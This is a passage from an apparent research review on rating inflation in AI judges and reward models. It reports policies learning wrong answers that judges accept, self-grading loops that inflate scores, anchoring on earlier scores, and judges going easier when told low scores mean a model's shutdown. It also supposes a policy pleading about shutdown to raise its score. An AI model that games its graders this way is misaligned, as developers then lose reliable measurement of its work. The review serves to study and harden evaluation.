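| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
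| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Every judge, including models from other companies, accepted a larger share of wrong answers after the training. Llama's rate rose least, but it still ended up accepting 57% of the wrong answers and only 65% of the right ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

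Requiring three judges to agree helped little. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about $0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918 \approx 47\%$ of the wrong answers. They accepted 55%, barely less than Llama alone. Zhou attributes this to all of the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible-looking answer is more likely to be accepted by every judge.

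Training the policy against all three judges made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't improve. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against several judges apparently teaches the policy to make errors that other judges accept too.

### Having the judge answer first

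The best remedy in Zhou's experiments was to have the judge solve the problem and write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. This method still needs no reference answer.

The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2% of them, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers.

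The rule works because a wrong answer now passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge solves the problems independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, which puts the limit at 7%. The 71.9% false-positive rate under the recompute instruction is about ten times that, so the policy's answer must have influenced the verdict.

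Zhou attributes the improvement to committing first, but the judge probably also had more tokens to reason with. The same model solved only about 21% of the test problems as a policy with its reasoning suppressed, so it must have reasoned at greater length as a judge to reach 93%. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its verdict. In the programming experiment, where judges could use up to 12,288 tokens, committing first reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than on the mathematics problems.

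The rule also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers on the test subset. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward prevented the false rise in scores without teaching the policy to solve more problems.

Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't do the task. On the programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The comparison is also simplest when there is one short answer to match, which essays and most medical advice don't have.

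### When the scores hardly rise

Much of the size of Zhou's main result comes from suppressing the model's reasoning. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy was far higher and the gap far smaller:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
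| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

When the policy could reason, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but few answers were wrong. The gap can therefore be small even when the judge is poor, and the judge's errors would become a problem again on harder questions. The programming experiment shows that this problem can arise without an artificial handicap, since only about 30% of the policy's programs worked even though it could reason freely.

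All of Zhou's policies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the self-training usually lasted only two rounds. Larger models may be better at spotting false answers, but they may also write more convincing ones, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

The outcome also depended on chance. Zhou repeated the self-training five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two it ended at 60% and 64%. The judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers at the start of all five runs, so a single run without a rise is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

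## Judges that see their own earlier scores

An unchanged judge that scores each answer separately can't become more generous over time, because nothing from one call reaches the next. That changes when the prompt also contains earlier drafts, scores or feedback. The judge's score $s$ then depends on the history $H$ as well as on the answer $x$. The effect of the history is the difference

$$s(x, H) - s(x, \varnothing),$$

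where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty history. If this difference grows from round to round, the same work earns higher and higher scores from an unchanged model.

### Essays revised over five rounds

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays for college applications. One instance of a model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another instance of the same model rewrote it. The two instances repeated this five times per essay, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in some runs and GPT-4 in others.

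The judge in this loop saw one or three earlier rounds, including its own feedback and scores. A second judge, the same model with the same instructions, saw only a single essay and did not influence the revisions. Human graders also saw single essays. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions from the same run of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop agreed fairly well with the human graders on the original essays. Its scores then rose far above theirs and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge without the history stayed close to the human graders throughout.

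Pan and colleagues call this "in-context reward hacking" and suggest that the author and the judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. But the judge without the history is also the same model, and it didn't overrate the revisions, so the extra points must come mainly from the history that the judge in the loop had seen. This is closer to rating inflation than to reward overoptimisation, because the same essay got a higher score when the prompt included its history.

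One published run suggests how this can happen. The judge's marks on five criteria averaged 5.8 for the original essay and 7.6 for the first revision, which mostly rephrased sentences. The judge then asked for more reflection on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The author added two closing sentences about that, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9 and the average to 8.6. A judge that sees its own request can reward the author for meeting it, whether or not the new sentences improve the essay. In the next round the author returned the same text unchanged, and the average fell to 8.0.

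The author's history mattered too. When the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The judge's history alone doesn't easily explain this, because a judge that saw three rounds should be too generous whatever the author saw. But each combination included only 23 essays, which may have been too few to detect a moderate gap.

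GPT-4's scores also exceeded the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose later and the gap narrowed, so part of the rise in GPT-4's scores reflected better work. Newer models don't always improve their work by revising it. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, every model tested made its answers worse when it revised them using only its own feedback.

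### The effect of a low earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and changed only the history, whereas the essay experiment changed both at once. They used 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. Eight models, all released in 2025 or earlier, scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

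Each model scored every text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no information about earlier attempts. In the second, it described the text as a revision. In the third, it also included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the score was random. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of text, condition and temperature, for a total of 192,000 calls.

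The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

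Only the last model's change in score is small enough to be chance, and the two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. Scores fell by an average of about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

These drops look like anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a new estimate toward itself. A judge might also become stricter on learning that a text has failed before, whatever the number. Closer tests of GPT-4.1 on two of the texts point to different explanations. The model gave a piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the full metadata, and an earlier score of 3.9 had almost the same effect as one of 1.0. For a summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

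The summary fits a simple rule for anchoring. Let $q$ be the score without any history, $a$ the earlier score and $w$ the weight the judge gives it:

$$s = (1-w)\,q + w\,a.$$

For this summary, $q$ was 4.25 and the earlier scores averaged 2.48. With $w = 0.27$, the rule predicts an average of 3.77, and the measured average was 3.82. The rule also implies that an earlier score of 5 would have raised the new one, but Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test earlier scores of 4 or more because they were imitating a workflow in which accepted work is never scored again.

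Their test on categories gives better evidence that seeing an earlier verdict makes the judge more likely to repeat it, not just stricter. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories: compliant, drifting from their stated purpose, and prohibited. When the prompt presented a randomly chosen wrong category as the earlier verdict, the share of answers with that category rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. Strictness alone wouldn't explain this, since many of the wrong categories were milder than the right one.

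### Anchoring and upward drift

Anchoring keeps scores near their earlier level, so it can't by itself make them climb steadily. Suppose a draft deserves a 6 and never changes, and the judge gives equal weight to the draft and to its previous score. The table also includes two judges that expect each revision to be one point better:

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
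| No history | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Anchoring after a high first score | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Anchoring after a low first score | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Anchoring, with an expected gain of one point | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Previous score plus one, ignoring the draft | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

With an expected gain $g$, the score approaches $q + wg/(1-w)$, which is 7 in this example. The score levels off because the judge still gives some weight to the draft. If the judge ignored the draft altogether, the score would keep rising. The GPT-3.5 judge's scores also rose and then levelled off, which fits such a limit.

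Anchoring alone doesn't explain why the GPT-3.5 judge was more generous than the judge without the history. If the drafts improve from 6 to 10 in steps of one point, a judge that averages each draft's true score with its own previous score would score them 6, 6.5, 7.3, 8.1 and 9.1. The lower earlier scores make it too harsh on the later drafts, so something else must have raised the GPT-3.5 judge's scores.

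In the third row of the table, the score rises only because the first score was too low. This is likely to happen in loops that send back only rejected work. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored revised versions of papers they had rejected. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by AI. Some of the papers had probably scored low the first time by bad luck, and these would tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody had revised them and the reviewers had not seen their history.

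### Do judges expect revisions to be better?

Measurements don't show that AI judges generally associate revision with higher quality, although *BiasScope* (2026) lists a "refinement-aware bias" among their known faults and attributes it partly to such an association. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six models score refined answers with and without their refinement history. The history raised the average score by 0.09 to 0.17 points for four of the models and lowered it by 0.24 and 0.29 points for the other two, so the changes almost exactly cancel across all six. In the creative-writing test of GPT-4.1, the revision label on its own also lowered the score.

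A judge can also become harsher after seeing other people's work. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), models scored each passage's relevance to a query, either in a list or one at a time. Claude Sonnet and Nova Pro gave most passages far lower scores in a list, except at the very start. GPT-4o's scores hardly differed.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, varied the length of the history. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts on other items. On average the shift was as large after 5 verdicts as after 50, so it resembled a single step more than a climb. (In a follow-up with one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, longer histories did add to it.)

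The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that verdicts move toward the earlier ones, and more strongly after a run of "no". But as the study defines its bias score, the figure for those runs means a move away from "no". In the follow-up with code reviews, histories of mostly "yes" and of mostly "no" both made "yes" more likely. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but weak evidence that generous verdicts lead to more generous ones.

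### Where scores carry over in practice

Reward models usually score each answer separately during training, so they have no earlier scores to anchor on. Kapetanovic and colleagues name several systems that pass scores forward: refinement loops that attach the last score to a revised draft, judges that continue from their own previous evaluation, and chains of models in which one model's label is included in the next model's input.

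Graders also see their earlier scores when they mark many people's work in one conversation. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 student reports, either separately or with all the earlier gradings in the prompt. The grades differed significantly. Of the reports that people had marked as weak, 42% fell in the bottom fifth when graded separately, compared with 33% or 25% when graded with the history, depending on the order. These percentages fit five, four and three out of twelve reports, so this last difference could easily be chance.

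To save money, some developers put many items into a single prompt, so the model writes each verdict with its earlier ones in context. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this in *Judged in Company*, using small models and batches of 25 items. When they replaced a model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7 to 23% of its decisions changed. Overall agreement with human labels was almost the same whether the model graded items in batches or separately, so an accuracy check could easily miss the problem.

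### Hiding the history

Telling a judge to ignore earlier scores doesn't work reliably. Kapetanovic and colleagues added such a warning when GPT-4.1 scored the summary. The size of the earlier score then made no difference, but the metadata still lowered the average by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for a step-by-step assessment increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better on the business messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong category in the prompt.

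Removing the history is more dependable, because the judge can't anchor on a score it never receives. In the essay experiment, this was enough to keep GPT-3.5's scores close to the human ones. It can also keep a judge from changing its verdict when someone argues with it. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine models changed their verdicts far more often when someone disputed those verdicts in the same conversation than when the researchers repeated or trivially altered the prompt. Where the right answer was known, the changes made under dispute were mostly for the worse.

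Starting a new session doesn't necessarily make a reviewer better at finding faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs and documents. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a review in a new session scored 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a first review in the session that had produced the work. A second review in that old session, with the first one visible, scored 21.7%. The lower score may not have been due to generosity. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another experiment by Song in which a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms.

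If the whole history is hidden in a refinement loop, the judge can't check whether the author has dealt with its earlier comments. Developers can avoid this by using two calls, one that sees the history and writes the feedback, and another that sees only the current draft and gives the score. The second judge in the essay experiment worked this way. Separating the calls removes the influence of earlier scores, but the author can still learn to write drafts that a judge overrates on first reading.

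## Judges that are retrained or replaced

An unchanged judge can give the same answer a higher score only if its prompt includes a history. Retraining or replacing the judge can raise the score without one, because changing the weights can also change the standard. Developers often change their scorers by retraining a reward model on new preferences, training a model that acts as both author and judge, or switching to a vendor's newer model. Each of these changes could cause rating inflation in the strict sense, but it isn't clear what a higher score from a reward model would mean.

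### Reward models have no zero point

The Bradley-Terry formula, on which reward models are trained, uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant $c$ to both changes nothing:

$$\sigma\big((r(a)+c)-(r(b)+c)\big)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

A model that scores two answers 2 and 1 predicts the same choice as one that scores them 102 and 101, so both fit the preference data equally well. The constant added to the scores can even differ from question to question, because the formula only compares answers to the same question.

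Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that need no separate reward model, makes this freedom visible. The reward it implies for answer $y$ to question $x$, as Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) write it in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

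The first term compares how likely the trained model and a reference model are to write the answer, and $\beta$ sets the scale. $Z(x)$ depends only on the question, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, and nobody has to calculate it.

Suppose a developer trains one reward model in January and another in June, and they give the same set of answers average scores of 2.1 and 3.4. The 1.3-point difference may come entirely from the random numbers that training started with, so it doesn't show that the June model is more generous. Scores from the same model can still be compared. If the June model scores a new policy's answers 0.8 points above the old policy's answers to the same questions, any constant it adds to every score cancels out, and the 0.8 reflects a difference in how it rates the two sets of answers.

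In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) rescale each reward model's rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before comparing their distributions across models. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes any difference in average reward between the models.

An AI judge's average scores from before and after retraining are comparable if the judge marks against a described scale. For example, if the instructions reserve a 5 for an answer without flaws, a 5 has the same intended meaning before and after retraining.

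### A model that grades its own gradings

The clearest case of a judge's standard rising comes from experiments in which one language model is both the policy and the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each question and grade them out of 5. They used DPO to make answers like the highest-scoring one more likely than answers like the lowest-scoring one. The updated model then wrote and graded the next batch.

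Between the first and third versions, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its answers also became more than twice as long, which may account for some of the wins. Both measures concern which answer is better, so they don't show whether the model began to score answers of the same quality higher.

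*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for the judge. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and first gave it some practice at grading answers that people had ranked. One round of the main training went as follows:

1. The model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 questions.
2. It graded each answer eleven times, with a short justification and a score out of 5. The gradings differed because the model chose its words partly at random. The average of the eleven was the answer's score.
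3. For each question, the researchers paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Among answers with similar scores, they could pick a short one as the winner and a long one as the loser, to keep answers from growing.
4. For each question, they also took the answer whose eleven scores varied most. The model compared its own gradings of that answer, two at a time, and chose the one that applied the rubric more accurately.
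5. DPO then made the model more likely to write answers like the winning answers and gradings like the winning gradings.

The updated model took over all three jobs (author, judge and judge of gradings) in the next round.

The researchers had the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer a separate set of questions, then had the judge grade those answers at different stages of its training. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds. Because the answers came from an unchanged model, the rise can't be due to better answers.

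### How the scores fed on themselves

The cause shows up in the fourth step, where the model chose between its own gradings:

| How often the model preferred | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The higher of two different scores | 63% | 98% |
| The first grading listed, when the scores were equal | 48% | 88% |

Suppose one grading of an answer gives it a 4 and another gives it a 5. In the first round, 63 of 100 such comparisons favour the 5 and 37 favour the 4, a net push of 26 towards higher scores. After training on these preferences, the model gives more 5s. The same model then judges which gradings are accurate, and if it would give the answer a 5, it tends to choose the grading that did. In the second round, 98 comparisons favour the higher score and 2 favour the lower one, so the net push rises to 96.

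The selection of training pairs probably strengthened the effect. For each answer, the researchers kept only the gradings that did best and worst across all comparisons. A grading with a slight advantage in each comparison has a larger advantage over ten comparisons.

The 63% in the first round isn't necessarily a fault. If most answers were good, an accurate judge of gradings would prefer the higher score more than half the time, because an answer that deserves a 5 can only be wrongly scored too low. But for 98% to be right, the lower score would have to be the mistake almost every time, even though the researchers had picked answers on which the gradings disagreed most. By then the model was close to following a simple rule of taking the higher score or, if the scores were equal, the first grading. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to correct for the preference for the first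 position, but they had no such correction for the preference for high scores.

A revised judge can also score the same work higher because the old standard was wrong. *JET* (2026), a study of programs that run AI agents, compared a judge that was revised over time with one that used a fixed rubric, on identical records of the agents' work. The revised judge predicted the true rewards for partly completed tasks with 23 to 25% less error. The fixed judge gave too little credit for partial progress, although it was more accurate on complete failures.

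The Meta-Rewarding experiment has no human scores on the same five-point scale, so it can't show whether 4.1 or 4.7 was closer to what the answers deserved. But the loop increased the model's preference for high scores without giving it new information about the answers, so inflation is the better description.

Retraining alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a judge more generous. In Zhou's self-training experiment, the judge's weights also changed every round, but the new answers accounted for the whole rise in the pass rate. That experiment trained only on answers, while Meta-Rewarding also trained on gradings, so training could reward generous grading directly.

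### Better answers on a crowded scale

The answers improved while the scores inflated, and by some measures so did the judging:

| | Before the first round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Agreement with GPT-4's preferences, ignoring ties | 51.8% | 57.2% | 56.6% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
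| Rank correlation with human rankings | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A GPT-4 model outside the loop decided the win rates, so they don't depend on the inflated scores. When the judge wasn't trained, the same procedure reached only 35.5% after four rounds, which suggests that training the judge helped the policy.

The evidence for better judging is weaker. The second row is based on at most 170 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points. The correlation with human rankings was highest after the second round, when the scores had already inflated, and then fell almost to its starting value. A judge can therefore become more generous and better at ranking at the same time. The training uses only the order of the answers, so adding half a point to every score does no harm as long as there is room at the top of the scale.

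That room was running out. Let $s_0$ and $s_2$ be the judge before training and after two rounds, and $x_0$ and $x_2$ the answers that the original model and the twice-trained model write. The rise in the average that a developer would see is

$$s_2(x_2)-s_0(x_0)=\big[s_2(x_0)-s_0(x_0)\big]+\big[s_2(x_2)-s_2(x_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the judge, which was at least 0.6 points. The second is how much higher the new judge scores the new answers than the old ones. It must be less than 0.3, because the old answers already average more than 4.7 and the scale ends at 5. So even a large improvement in the answers would have looked small next to the inflation.

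*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this saturation as a limitation, one that the judge's tendency to give high scores sped up. If all seven answers to a question get a 5, there is no winner or loser to train on. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes the same problem in reinforcement learning that scores a group of translations and rewards each one for beating the group's average. When a judge gives most of them the maximum score, the differences shrink and the model has little to learn from.

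The Meta-Rewarding judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allowed only whole points. These scores are all high, but they still separate good answers from very good ones, which partly relieved the crowding. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round and trained the model only on answering in the last two.

### Later self-judging models

Training can also lose the contrast between chosen and rejected answers when the judge stays the same. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated self-rewarding training with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from every round. The gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Because GPT-4o-mini was not part of the training, the answers themselves must have become more alike. The researchers then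 took rejected answers from the original model when they scored lower, and chosen answers from a more advanced version when they scored higher. This kept the gap open, and the win rate against a standard opponent reached 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested whether a self-rewarding judge stays consistent from one round to the next. They compared a Mistral model's verdicts with the preferences implied by its DPO training. On the pairs the model had just trained on, the implied preferences should closely follow the verdicts of the previous round's judge. The current judge disagreed with the implied preferences on 48 to 50% of these pairs, about the rate expected by chance, so either the judge had changed a great deal or its verdicts were mostly noise to begin with. They suggest that judging may fail to improve because the training doesn't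 supervise it directly. They improved the policy's win rate by training the verdicts and the implied preferences to agree and using only pairs on which they did.

Some newer designs reward the judge for something other than its verdict. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trains a model that invents questions, a model that answers them and a judge that scores both. Part of the judge's reward depends only on format. The judge gets 1 if its output contains exactly one readable score, 0.5 if it contains several and 0 otherwise. It earns the same reward for a score of 9 as for a score of 2, so this part of the training can't favour generous scoring. Scores could still drift as a side effect of other training.

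*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other judgments, notes that the gains from Meta-Rewarding slow in later rounds. These later studies mostly concern win rates and ranking accuracy, not the average score on a fixed set of answers. The evidence that a judge can train itself to give higher scores therefore still comes mainly from one model with 8 billion parameters over two rounds.

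### Fresh labels from outside the loop

Retraining can have the opposite effect if the new labels come from a different source. Many developers collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues simulated this process. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger model supplied the gold scores. It had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models had 70 million or 160 million and the policy had 410 million. Each of the four rounds added gold preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions.

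In the first round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its average gold score dropped below zero once it had moved far enough from its starting point. In later rounds, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between it and the reward model's score narrowed. The new labels covered the kinds of answers the policy had learned to write, which the first reward model had not been trained on. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

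Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far gave the best results. The larger amount of data could explain this, since the fourth reward model had four times as much as the first. The freshness of the labels must matter too, because reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions also did far better than the first.

Wolf and colleagues found that the most reliable method was to restart from the original policy in every round. When they continued from the latest policy instead, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite fresh labels, because the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change much.

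Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to settle on a reward model that stays the same when retrained on the answers it has brought about. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, retrained the reward model at every step and used a mathematics checker as the outside source. The checker uses fixed rules to compare final answers. It misses many correct answers, but about 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. At each step, the researchers took an answer the checker had accepted, had a language model rewrite it into a wrong one, and trained the reward model to score the original higher.

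With a frozen reward model, the average reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, after about 120 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 55% before training to 30% by the end. With the retrained reward model, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58%. Training on the checker's verdicts alone gave almost the same accuracy, so retraining mainly helped by preventing the collapse.

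Rewards of 0.5 alone aren't good evidence of a steady standard. Each update used only the difference between two scores, so the overall level could have drifted without affecting the training. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test, which stayed at about 89.7% throughout, is better evidence. If its scores had all drifted upward, it would presumably have started to accept wrong answers on that test.

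Fresh labels usually come from people, whose standards also move, as they did on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes there rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month per unchanged model. Most of this rise was common to all the unchanged models, as only 0.19 points remained when the researchers subtracted the change in the other unchanged models. A developer who retrained a judge on such votes would make it stricter. Labels that record only which answer is better are safer, because a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out.

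### When a newer model becomes the judge

Many teams use a general-purpose model as their judge, without training it, and replace it when a better or cheaper one appears. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues audited two such upgrade paths, one through four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the other through four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

A larger judge wasn't always a more accurate one:

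| Test | Accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy of Qwen3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar, pairs designed to mislead judges | 46% | 68% |
| PandaLM, general pairs | 78% | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63% | 69% |
| Judge's Verdict, single answers on a three-level scale | 60% | 53% |

The two declines are small enough to be due to chance. Of the eighteen single upgrades that Yang and colleagues tested, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a reliable difference, and only on LLMBar and the Arena votes. No step from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

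A new judge can be as accurate as the old one and still give different verdicts. Two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs could agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 40% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. A team that replaces one with the other could see its product's win rate change even though the product is the same.

The judges' biases also differed. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of LLMBar pairs when the two answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models did so on 12 to 15%. The small model scored 0.55 on a measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless extra text, and the MiniMax models scored about 0.13. A chatbot that writes long answers would therefore probably win less often if its developers replaced the small Qwen3 judge with a MiniMax one, and it might seem to have become worse.

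The audit shows that changing the judge changes how answers are measured, but it provides no evidence that newer judges are more generous. In three of its four tests, the judge picks the better of two answers, so there is no average score that could rise. In the fourth, the judge gives marks, but the audit measures only how often they match human marks and whether they rank the answers similarly. Neither measure shows whether a judge is too generous or too strict.

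Li compared the scores of two Gemini models with fixed human labels. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the scores for the same items by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, both for general answers and for summaries. The rise in the Meta-Rewarding experiment was at least 0.12 when converted to the same scale. The newer Gemini model also belongs to a cheaper product line, so the difference may have little to do with its being newer. When Li kept the same model and gave it stricter instructions, the scores fell.

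A replacement like this raises scores once. For scores to climb year after year, as they did on the labour platform, each new judge would usually have to be more generous than the one before. Neither study can show whether this happens, because Li compared only two versions and the audit followed four MiniMax releases without measuring how generously they scored.

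## Whether the human cause has a counterpart in AI judges

On the labour platform, according to Filippas and colleagues, employers raised their ratings because a bad rating harms the worker and part of that harm comes back to the employer. The AI scores in the previous sections rose for other reasons: answers adapted to a judge's errors, a prompt contained earlier scores, or training favoured generous gradings. A cost like the employers' could still influence some AI judges. To look for one, it helps to split the human explanation into four premises:

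- The rater knows that the score has consequences.
- The rater bears part of the harm that a low score does, as guilt or as trouble.
- What counts as a bad score depends on the ratings that others currently give.
- Raters adjust their own ratings as those of others change.

A rater who knows about the harm a low rating causes, and bears some of it, has a reason to be lenient. Average ratings will keep rising only if the meaning of a score also changes as other people's ratings change, and raters adjust to the new meaning.

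How far each premise can hold depends on the kind of scorer:

| | Frozen reward model | Prompted judge | Judge in training | AI agents that rate each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information about consequences | Only if the answer mentions them | Only if the prompt mentions them | From its prompt or training data | From instructions and memory |
| A share of the harm | None | None known | Only if harsh scores lower its training reward | Possible, if the rated agent can respond |
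| A standard that depends on current ratings | No | Only if the prompt shows them | Yes, if the training data reflect them | Yes, if agents see each other's ratings |
| Adjustment over time | None | Only if the prompt changes | With each update | Through memory |

The human explanation applies least to a frozen reward model, because the model receives only a question and an answer. A policy could write in its answer that a low score would get it shut down, and the reward model might have learned to score answers with such pleas higher. That would give the policy another scoring error to exploit, but it would not change the reward model's standard.

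### Telling a judge what a low score will lead to

One experiment measured the effect of telling AI judges, in the prompt, about the consequences of their ratings. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. The set included good answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline answers, which describe something risky without proper warnings.

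Each model judged the answers under four system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the others added one of three consequences: consistently low scores would lead to the rated model's retraining, consistently low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or consistently high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

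The table shows the share of borderline answers that each judge called unsafe, for 150 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests:

| Judge | Neutral prompt | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to shutdown | High scores lead to wide release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
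| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All the judges became more lenient under all three prompts, though some of the individual differences could be due to chance. A drop of 6 percentage points is only nine answers out of 150.

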